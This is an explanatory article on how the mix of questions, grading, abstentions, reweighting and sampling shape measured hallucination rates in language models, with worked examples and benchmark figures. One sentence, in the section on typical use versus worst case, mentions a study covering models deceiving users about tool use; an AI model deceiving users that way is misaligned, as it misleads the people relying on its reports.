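# How the choice of questions determines measured hallucination rates in language models

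## What a hallucination rate is and why the questions decide it

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, which sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. A hallucination rate is how often a model hallucinates on a particular set of questions. Developers and researchers quote these rates to compare models or to show progress between releases. The same model can be wrong a few percent of the time on one set of questions and close to half the time on another, even when both rates are measured correctly.

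### Hallucination, abstention, prompt

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For measurement, it works better to define a hallucination slightly more widely, as a statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or has no basis. The research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mentions another common definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data hallucinates under OpenAI's definition but not under this one. The paper also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt (such as a miscount of the letters in a word the user typed), from extrinsic ones, which contradict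 the training data or the outside world. Tests of factual knowledge measure extrinsic hallucinations.

In their lead example, Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. "I don't know" would have been an abstention, an answer in which the model says it does not know or declines to give the fact. An abstention is not a hallucination, but its effect on the rate depends on how the tester counts it.

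A prompt is the text a model receives, usually a question along with any earlier conversation. The prompt distribution is the population of prompts a tester draws from, including how common each one is. When a chatbot is in use, that population is everything its users send. A benchmark is a fixed test that many groups run on many models, and its prompt distribution is a list of questions that normally all carry equal weight.

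### The rate as an average

Kalai and colleagues write a model's error rate as a sum over prompts and responses. Split into two parts, the sum is

$$\text{rate} = \sum_{c} \mu(c) \sum_{r \in \mathcal{E}_c} \hat{p}(r \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is a prompt, $r$ is a possible response, and $\mu$ is the prompt distribution, so $\mu(c)$ is the probability of drawing $c$. The model gives response $r$ to prompt $c$ with probability $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$, and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the set of wrong responses to $c$. The inner sum is the probability that the model errs on one particular prompt. This can fall between 0 and 1 because models usually generate text with some randomness and can answer the same question differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did. The outer sum averages these error probabilities over all prompts, weighting each prompt by its probability of being drawn.

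The model determines only $\hat{p}$, while the tester chooses $\mu$. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time on Einstein's birthday and 90% of the time on Kalai's. If 99 users in 100 ask about Einstein and the other asks about Kalai, the rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 1.9%. A test that asks each question equally often gives 45.5%. In practice, testers estimate the rate from a sample of prompts instead of computing the full sum. They collect an answer or two to each prompt and count the errors.

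Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already described both extremes of this dependence. If the prompts themselves contain all the facts, a model need not hallucinate. At the other extreme, one can take any model, find the single prompt on which it does worst, and test it only on that prompt. Their candidate begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation. A tester who can choose any prompts can therefore move an unchanged model's hallucination rate from near zero to its maximum.

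The formula counts a whole response as right or wrong, which suits questions with one-word answers. Longer answers mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, had three systems of the time write short biographies, which averaged 26 to 41 separate claims each, depending on the system. A single sentence often contained both a true claim and a false one. Long answers can therefore be scored by a claim-level rate, the share of individual claims that are wrong, or a response-level rate, the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If a biography makes thirty claims and gets only one date wrong, about 3% of its claims are wrong, but the whole biography counts as wrong in the response-level rate.

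Min and colleagues define their score for an answer $y$, with $A_y$ the list of its single facts, as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\text{the source supports } a]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the reference source, here Wikipedia, supports the fact and 0 when it does not. The model's score is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers, excluding abstentions, and the claim-level error rate is one minus that average. Every answer counts equally, whatever its length. If one answer makes two claims, one of them wrong, and another makes 38 claims, all correct, averaging by answer gives an error rate of 25%, while pooling the 40 claims gives 2.5%.

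### One model, several tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5 that August, gives an unusually clear example of how the choice of questions affects the hallucination rate, because it reports one model's results on several very different factual tests. The model is gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI has since released newer models with their own system cards.

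In the first test, OpenAI used production prompts, which resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and let the model browse the web. According to the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the model's claims contained a minor or major error, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

OpenAI took further prompts from two public benchmarks that call for long answers. LongFact consists of questions, written by a language model, about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, consists of requests for biographies. OpenAI reports the rates with web access in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and the rates without it in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

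The last test was SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built it for *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and kept a question only if at least one of four earlier model answers to it was wrong. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, which leaves about 5% for abstentions. OpenAI labels the 40% "hallucination rate".

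| Questions | What the percentage counts | With web | Without web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production prompts | Claims with any error | 4.5% | – |
| Production prompts | Responses with a major error | 4.8% | – |
| LongFact, concepts | Wrong claims | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | Wrong claims | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore | Wrong claims | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA | Questions answered wrongly | – | 40% |

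With the same web access, the hallucination rate on production traffic is several times higher than the rates on LongFact and FActScore, so real traffic is not necessarily easier than benchmark questions.

### What else changed along with the questions

It would be a mistake to attribute the whole ninefold difference between 4.5% and 40% to SimpleQA's obscure questions, because almost everything else about the two tests also differs.

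Web access is the easiest difference to isolate, because OpenAI ran LongFact and FActScore with and without it. Removing it multiplied the error rate by about 1.6 on LongFact's concept questions and by 3.7 on FActScore's biographies. But even the highest offline figure on these sets is less than a tenth of the SimpleQA figure.

Answer length and the unit of counting probably matter more. In a long answer, the model chooses most of the facts it states, and many of them are easy. For example, OpenAI's instructions to its grader split a two-sentence reply about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he is an attorney. Each SimpleQA question asks for one hard fact, and the answer is graded on that fact alone. A model that gets a biography right except for an award date might score 97% on the biography and zero on a question about the date.

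The two production figures, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, are also close only by coincidence. The model gave 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 7.5 claims in all. If errors, major and minor, were spread randomly across claims, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The response-level figure is much lower because it excludes minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in a few bad answers.

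The measured rate also depends on the grader. Production prompts have no answer key, so OpenAI had a language model with web access extract the claims and look for errors, and had people judge the same claims independently. The grader and the people agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, which it took as grounds for trusting the grader. That may be justified, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims is a lot when the measured error rate is only 4.5%, so that figure deserves less confidence than a comparison between two models scored by the same grader.

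o3, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers for LongFact and FActScore. It listed the claims, then checked them in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim. o3 was also one of the models tested, and 12.7% of its own claims on production prompts were wrong. SimpleQA's grading is more reliable because the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference answer that two people had agreed on. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two. They estimated that around 3% of the questions in the set were faulty.

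Letting a model abstain can change its measured hallucination rate as much as any other factor on the list. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports two runs of GPT-5-mini on the same SimpleQA questions. Given only the questions, the model answered 20.8% wrongly and left 63.2% unanswered. When also instructed to always make its best guess, it answered nearly all of them and got 76.7% wrong. The older o4-mini answered almost every question even without the instruction, and its error rate rose only from 76.8% to 79.3% when the instruction was added.

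Abstentions can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports wrong answers to 40% of questions for gpt-5-thinking and 26% for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half the questions. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the error rates are about 42% for gpt-5-thinking and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. In long answers, a model can similarly lower its error rate without declining to answer, by leaving out doubtful facts. The number of correct claims is a partial check on this. For example, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, only slightly fewer than o3's 7.7, so it did not reach its lower error rate by writing much less.

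For SimpleQA, we can't tell from the card how much of the gap comes from the questions themselves, because OpenAI changed too many other things at once. But a narrower comparison is possible. With the web off and the same grader and unit, gpt-5-thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong on LongFact's concept questions and 3.7% on biographies. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, also found that the questions matter. It tested 17 models on the same prompts, and which prompt they were answering explained 34% of the variance in the outcome. Those prompts all came from one benchmark, so the share could well be larger across the much wider range of things people ask chatbots.

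### Typical use and the worst case

People who quote hallucination rates often confuse two quantities. The typical-use rate is the rate over the questions people ordinarily send to a deployed model, so $\mu$ is the real traffic. The elicited worst-case rate is the rate a tester finds after choosing or searching for questions that provoke errors. OpenAI's 4.5% estimates the typical-use rate for ChatGPT with browsing. SimpleQA's 40% is closer to a worst-case rate but isn't quite one, because the question writers selected questions that earlier models got wrong and never searched for the weak points of gpt-5-thinking. A worst-case rate also depends on how hard the tester searches. A patient tester who is allowed to repeat one bad prompt can get close to 100% on many models, so the time it took to find the prompt is more informative than the rate.

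An ordinary user mostly needs the typical-use rate, preferably for the kind of question that user asks. The 4.5% figure is of little use to someone who mainly looks up minor award winners. A buyer, such as a law firm choosing a research assistant for its staff, also needs a typical-use rate, but for its own prompts, which no published figure covers. The firm can measure that rate most reliably by testing a sample of those prompts with the same web access and instructions its staff will have.

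Developers need both rates, because they can show different amounts of progress. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims on production prompts fell by 65%, while wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by only 13%, from 46% to 40%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related study at OpenAI, which tried to predict whether a given kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. Where the real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying a sample of ordinary conversations with the new model predicted the direction 92% of the time. Prompts selected because earlier models had failed on them predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. The study covered disallowed content and misaligned actions such as deceiving users about tool use, so it is a reasonable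 guess, but still a guess, that factual errors behave the same way.

A regulator can estimate the scale of everyday harm by multiplying the typical-use rate by the number of responses. At 4.8%, a million responses contain 48,000 with a major error. But the rate is a poor guide to rare and serious failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million. A regulator worried about invented drug doses therefore needs tests designed to elicit them, and then an estimate of how often people send prompts like the ones that produced them.

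## The arithmetic of question mixes

No tester can measure a model's error rate on every prompt that people might send. Testers can instead sort prompts into classes, or strata, such as questions about obscure people, and measure one error rate for each. If $W_h$ is the share of prompts that fall in stratum $h$, and $e_h$ is the model's error rate there, the overall rate is

$$\text{rate} = \sum_h W_h \, e_h$$

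Each group of questions adds its share of the mix times its error rate to the overall error rate. For example, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. If similar questions made up 1% of its traffic and had the same error rate, they would add 0.4 percentage points to its overall rate. The rest of that rate would depend on the other 99% of traffic, which SimpleQA does not sample.

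### How a ranking reverses

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models, A and B, answer three kinds of question: those about familiar facts, those about obscure facts, and those with false premises, which assume something untrue (such as "Why did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?"). The test contains far more of the difficult kinds than real traffic does.

| | Share of traffic | Share of test | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
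|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 90% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Obscure facts | 9% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| False premises | 1% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Overall, on traffic** | | | **5.0%** | **5.6%** |
| **Overall, on the test** | | | **32.4%** | **16.8%** |

On traffic, A's three contributions are 1.8, 2.7 and 0.5 points, which add up to 5.0, and B's are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.2, which add up to 5.6. On the test, A's are 0.4, 12 and 20 points, which add up to 32.4, and B's are 0.8, 8 and 8, which add up to 16.8. Each ranking is correct for its own mix. But a buyer who saw only the test would choose B, whose total there is about half of A's, and the buyer's users would then get slightly more wrong answers than with A.

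Small changes in the mix could also reverse A's lead on traffic. If obscure facts rose from 9% of traffic to just over 14%, replacing familiar ones, B would have the lower rate. The same would happen if false premises rose from 1% to about 3%. Ranking these two models for typical use therefore requires knowing the traffic shares quite precisely.

A reversal is possible only if each model is better in at least one stratum. If A had the lower error rate in all three, it would also have the lower overall rate on every mix, because both models' rates are averaged with the same positive weights.

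This guarantee does not hold for every kind of score. Researchers often rate hallucination detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. The two answers can come from different strata, so AUROC also depends on how a detector's scores compare across strata. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 detectors on 11,019 answers from one model to four sets of questions. In 66 pairs of detectors, one had the higher AUROC on each of the four sets but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them.

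Rankings on real benchmarks change when the prompts are weighted differently. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) reweighted the prompts of four benchmarks according to how similarly models performed on them. Scores changed by up to 10%, and some models rose or fell by as many as five places out of 14.

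Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on the size of such shifts. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let $d$ be the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along this scale to match the target mix, which is the mix whose rate one wants to know. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the target mix by at most $L \times d$. If $L$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.1, for example, a model that leads by more than 5 points on the target mix must also lead on the benchmark. Of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues analysed, 10 had a $d$ of at least 0.1, but they had no known target mix and so measured $d$ from an even spread of difficulty. Their figures therefore don't show how far those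 benchmarks are from real traffic.

### Reweighting

A tester who knows both mixes can correct a result from one to the other. Each prompt in stratum $h$ gets the weight $w_h = W_h / q_h$, where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of the target mix and $q_h$ is its share of the test. The estimate is the weighted average

$$\widehat{\text{rate}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $w_i$ is the weight of the stratum that prompt $i$ belongs to.

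In the example, a familiar question gets a weight of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, an obscure one 0.225 and a false premise 0.025. If the test has 1,000 prompts and model A makes exactly the expected number of errors, it makes 4 on familiar facts, 120 on obscure ones and 200 on false premises. The weighted errors are 18, 27 and 5, for a total of 50. The weights of all the prompts add up to 1,000, so the estimate is 50/1,000 = 5.0%, which is A's true rate on traffic. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use the same weighted average as the starting point for what they call deployment-weighted scores. To reduce the noise, they add easily collected information, such as a grading model's rating of each answer. They derive that version mathematically, but their experiments cover only the error rates of separate strata.

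Reweighting requires that the test contain prompts from every stratum of the target mix, because a stratum with $q_h = 0$ has no results to weight. The resulting uncertainty grows with the missing stratum's share of traffic. If the test had no false-premise questions, which make up 1% of traffic, the tester would know only that A's rate on traffic lies between 4.5% and 5.5%, since A could be right or wrong on all of them. Without obscure facts, the range would be 2.3% to 11.3%. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single project, only three projects were large enough to supply them, and no weighting could make up for the missing tasks from the other nine.

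Reweighting also requires the error rate within each stratum to be the same in the test as in traffic. This requirement is the harder one to meet in practice because "obscure facts" is a loose label. Test writers may pick harder obscure questions than users do, especially if they keep only questions that earlier models got wrong. If A errs on 30% of the test's obscure questions but only 15% of those in traffic, its true overall rate on traffic is about 3.7%, but reweighting still gives 5.0%, and the test results can't be used to detect the error.

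*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the difference between changing the mix of requests and changing the correct outcomes, in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. It used CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside what the assistant can handle. When such requests rose to 30% of the mix, the share of given answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought it back to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Another run kept the mix fixed and changed the correct outcomes. Reweighting could not help there because the mix had not changed, so newly labelled examples were needed.

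A tester can reduce this risk by using narrower strata, for instance by splitting obscure facts by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) measured a prompt's difficulty by its average score across all tested models, so that a prompt didn't count as hard merely because one model failed on it. Qiu also sorted SWE-bench tasks by difficulty. Drawing tasks evenly from projects of very different sizes had biased scores downward by 3 to 4 points, and weighting by difficulty removed most of that bias. But narrower strata each hold fewer prompts, so their error rates are noisier. They also require more detailed knowledge of traffic, which outsiders seldom have.

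### Sampling error

Even with the right mix, a test covers only a sample of the possible prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody has written down. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over that population. For $n$ independent prompts, each marked right or wrong, it is

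$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

where $e$ is the error rate. For model A and 1,000 random prompts from traffic, this gives about 0.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for the wider population are larger, and according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Neither error bar accounts for a change in the mix of questions. On 1,000 prompts in the 20/40/40 mix, A's interval is 32.4% plus or minus about 3 points, far above its 5.0% rate on traffic.

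Reweighting usually makes the estimate noisier, because a few prompts with large weights carry most of it. Statisticians summarise the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would carry about as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the 1,000 test prompts, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 4,070.5, so the effective sample size is about 246. Almost all of the loss comes from the 200 familiar questions, which represent 90% of traffic. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweighted questions to compare models fairly. Its effective sample size was typically about 90% of the actual one, but in the worst of 120 comparisons it was 14%.

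The figure of 246 is a rule of thumb that treats answers in all strata as equally unpredictable. Model A is nearly always right on familiar facts, so its answers there vary little, and 200 of them pin down the rate better than the rule suggests. Working out the error stratum by stratum gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 \, e_h (1-e_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of test prompts in stratum $h$. For A this is 0.91 points, as good as a random sample of about 570 prompts. For B, which errs more on familiar facts, it is 1.26 points, equivalent to about 330. The effective sample size is a useful warning, but a tester who has the error rates should use the full formula.

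### Rare strata

A plain random sample, by contrast, measures the overall rate well but rare strata badly. Of 1,000 random prompts from traffic, only about 10 will contain false premises. With 10 prompts, the standard error of A's 50% error rate on them is 16 points. If A gets five wrong, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%.

The usual formula can also fail outright with so few prompts. Model B, which errs on 20% of false premises, has about an 11% chance of getting all 10 right. The tester would then report an error rate of zero with a standard error of zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that these error bars are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend other methods for tests that small.

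To collect 400 false premises at random, a tester would need about 40,000 prompts. It is much cheaper to choose the number from each stratum in advance and reweight afterwards. Here are five ways to spend 1,000 prompts on model A, assuming the tester knows the traffic shares:

| Design | Familiar / obscure / false-premise prompts | Standard error, traffic rate | Standard error, false-premise rate |
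|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.69 points | 16 points |
| Test mix, reweighted | 200 / 400 / 400 | 0.91 points | 2.5 points |
| Equal thirds | 333 / 333 / 333 | 0.73 points | 2.7 points |
| Best for the traffic rate | 732 / 239 / 29 | 0.54 points | 9.3 points |
| Compromise | 700 / 200 / 100 | 0.56 points | 5.0 points |

The equal split follows *CoEval* (2026), a system for building custom tests that guarantees every stratum the same minimum number of questions so that common cases don't swamp rare ones. The best design for measuring the traffic rate, Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a number of prompts proportional to $W_h\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}$, its share multiplied by how much results vary within it. For most purposes the compromise looks like the best choice, because it measures the traffic rate better than a random sample and still gives a usable figure for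 false premises.

Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the test is supposed to find. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, guess them from a smaller model. They ask it each question ten times and sort the questions by how much its answers vary. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers than random sampling to reach the same precision. They also tried giving each question its own selection probability, which did no better than random sampling. Sometimes the small model was confident about a question when the large one was not. Such questions were unlikely to be selected, so they received a very large weight when they were.

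That risk grows when the errors are very rare. Importance sampling lets a tester sample mainly where failures are likely, then weight the results back to the original mix. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a search procedure to find failure-prone inputs and mixes in some ordinary ones to keep the weights from growing without limit. In principle, a tester can use this method to estimate the error rate in typical use from errors found by deliberate search. But the tester has to know how likely each prompt was to be sampled in the search and how likely it is to appear in traffic. An ordinary search for bad prompts provides neither number, and the worst result it finds keeps getting worse as the number of attempts grows.

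Even with both numbers, the estimate can be far off. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sampled answers from altered models and reweighted them to match the original model's probabilities. At one setting, the typical estimate was off by a factor of only 1.33, but one failure rate came out 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for the same case at a neighbouring setting, and that answer never appeared in the batch that produced the low estimate.

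### Questions that come in groups

All of these standard errors treat prompts as independent. But answers to questions about the same person or document tend to be right or wrong together, and so do claims within one answer. If $m$ items share a source and their results have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For example, 1,000 answers with 7.5 claims each, about as many as gpt-5-thinking makes per answer on production prompts, contain 7,500 claims. If the correlation within an answer were 0.2, those claims would carry about as much information as 3,300 independent ones.

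The effect can be large in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage, and 0.44 points without doing so. Qiu tested a model on arithmetic problems generated from templates, in which only details such as the numbers change. Scores on 100 problems varied between draws by 2.7 points when each problem had its own template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from 10 templates. A hallucination test with thousands of questions from a few dozen templates may therefore be much less precise than a test of the same size in which each question has its own template.

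Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6-point difference between A and B on traffic, a tester would need about 22,000 random prompts for each model. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one, because this cancels some of the random variation from the choice of prompts. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 11,000 prompts would be enough.

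### What counts as typical

So far every prompt in traffic has counted equally, but other weightings give other typical-use rates from the same logs. Suppose one programmer sends 91 of a day's 100 prompts, with an error rate of 2%, and nine other people send one prompt each, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 4.5% when counted by prompt and 27.2% when averaged by user. The first figure suits an engineer who wants to know how many wrong answers the system produces, and the second is closer to what a randomly chosen user experiences.

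Heavy users shape public data too. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. The researchers built an interface that lets people choose the kinds of prompt that matter to them and set the weight of each. It ranks models by votes, but the same approach would work for hallucination rates.

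Counting by conversation changes the result again. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, calculates a hallucination rate for each conversation and then averages those rates. If one conversation has a single reply, which is wrong, and another has 20 replies, one of them wrong, the average is 52.5%, although only 9.5% of all replies are wrong. The share of conversations with at least one wrong reply is 100%.

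Counting by claim gives long answers more influence and makes the mix depend partly on the model. If one model writes at length about familiar subjects and briefly about obscure ones, and another does the reverse, the first model's claims will come from an easier mix, even when both receive the same prompts.

Weighting by harm requires judging how much damage each error does, which existing severity scales only approximate. OpenAI separates major errors from minor ones, and *HumaniBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, instructs its grader to treat a small invented detail as less severe than a major false statement. Both scales measure how wrong an answer is rather than how much it harms someone who believes it. For example, a slightly wrong drug dose can do more damage than an entirely invented award.

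If errors in each stratum have a harm score $s_h$, models can be compared by their total harm, $\sum_h W_h \, e_h \, s_h$. For models A and B on traffic, let an error on a familiar or obscure fact count as 1 and an error on a false premise as $s$. A's total is then $4.5 + 0.5s$ and B's is $5.4 + 0.2s$, which are equal at $s = 3$. If accepting a false premise does more than three times the harm of getting a fact wrong, B is the safer model on this traffic, even though A makes fewer errors.

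## Tests drawn from public chat logs

The companies that run chatbots know what their users ask but rarely publish it. Outside researchers rely instead on public chat logs, collections of real conversations that users agreed to share. A random sample of such a log could in principle give a typical-use rate, but researchers filter the logs heavily before testing, and several of the best-known tests keep only the questions most likely to produce errors.

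### Three logs and their users

ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users posted conversations they wanted to show others, and the copy that researchers use holds about 100,000 of them. People presumably posted the funny or impressive ones, so the log is a poor guide to how often anything happens in ChatGPT conversations generally.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released one million conversations from their website, where anyone could chat with 25 models for free without registering. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side in Chatbot Arena, the forerunner of LMArena. About half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues describe most visitors as hobbyists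 and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostility towards chatbots, also treats these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models.

WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversation. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they expect that many users worked in computing. Users needed no account, which may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.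 One prompt designed to make the model write explicit stories appears 3,903 times, but only 211 users sent it.

The two large logs differ in what people asked. Most of the questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M concern coding and software. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 61.9% of the opening prompts asked for help with writing, 6.7% concerned coding and only 6.3% asked for factual information. The researchers classified prompts differently, which may explain part of the gap, but *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, also found more creative writing in WildChat. WildChat's user messages are also about four times as long on average. The same model could therefore have quite different hallucination rates on the two logs, even if researchers sampled both at random.

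### From a log to a test

To turn a log into a test, researchers discard unusable prompts, select among the rest, obtain answers and look for errors. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, published enough counts to show how much this removes. They started from the opening messages of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations:

| Prompts remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct English prompts of at least 32 characters | 516,771 |
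| After removing redacted and duplicate prompts | 294,333 |
| After removing prompts that fit no common topic | about 152,000 |
| After keeping only those with checkable answers | about 70,000 |
| After keeping only clear and generally useful ones | about 4,200 |
| After keeping those with the worst original answers | 1,000 |

Fewer than one prompt in 500 survived, and each step changed the kind of question that remained.

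Personal details such as names are blanked out in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and this eliminated 30.9% of the prompts, because nobody can answer a question about a person whose name is missing. Models often do worst on questions about people, so losing these prompts probably makes the measured hallucination rate too low.

Removing duplicates brings the sample closer to ordinary use, because some visitors sent thousands of identical prompts, and Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that scripts had probably submitted. But it also means that a question a hundred people asked independently counts only once, so common questions lose weight. If common questions are also easier, the measured hallucination rate goes up.

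Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sorted the remaining prompts into topics with a clustering algorithm, which groups texts by similarity. They dropped the 48.5% that the algorithm could not place, judging them too specific. This probably lowers the measured hallucination rate, because obscure subjects produce more errors. Two language models then rated the checkable prompts for clarity, general interest and whether a model could reasonably answer them. This step removed muddled requests, which models may misread but real users often send.

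Keeping only prompts with checkable answers produces a rate that overstates how often users in general meet a hallucination. Of the prompts that reached this step, 45.8% passed. If a model hallucinated in 30% of its answers to the prompts that passed and never in its answers to the rest, its rate over all of them would be about 14%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since a poem or an email can also contain a false claim, but still below 30%.

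Researchers also have to decide whether to grade the answer in the log, which is the one the user saw, or a newer model's answer to the same prompt.

### Tests that select hard questions

An early hallucination rate of 19.5% comes from questions that no user had sent. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 35,000 items, of which 30,000 are deliberately falsified answers for testing hallucination detectors. The other 5,000 are what the paper calls general user queries, with answers from ChatGPT. A language model wrote these queries, which come from the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, a small model from Stanford. A typical query is "Retrieve the oldest photo of a cat".

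Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT each question three times and kept the 5,000 questions whose answers were least alike, on the theory that a model will contradict itself when it is making things up. Three people then checked one answer to each question for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content, and the majority decided. They found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 answers. The labels look reliable, since agreement between the labellers was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

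If the selection worked as intended, the rate over all 52,000 instructions must be lower than 19.5%. It cannot be below 1.9%, the rate if none of the discarded questions had produced a hallucination. But answers can also differ because a request is open-ended. Three poems about autumn, for example, will have little in common even if none contains a false claim. The selection may therefore have raised the rate less than Li and colleagues intended.

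For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) took questions from real users but kept only those that had caused trouble. They searched ShareGPT for replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and "As an AI language model", which suggest that ChatGPT was struggling with the question. They trained a classifier on 4,270 such cases and as many ordinary ones, and it picked out 8,067 similar questions. GPT-4 sorted these into five types, and people checked the sorting. Finally, they put the questions to Alpaca and discarded those it handled without hallucinating, until they had 100 questions of each type. This last step is a form of adversarial filtering, in which researchers keep only the questions that some reference model got wrong.

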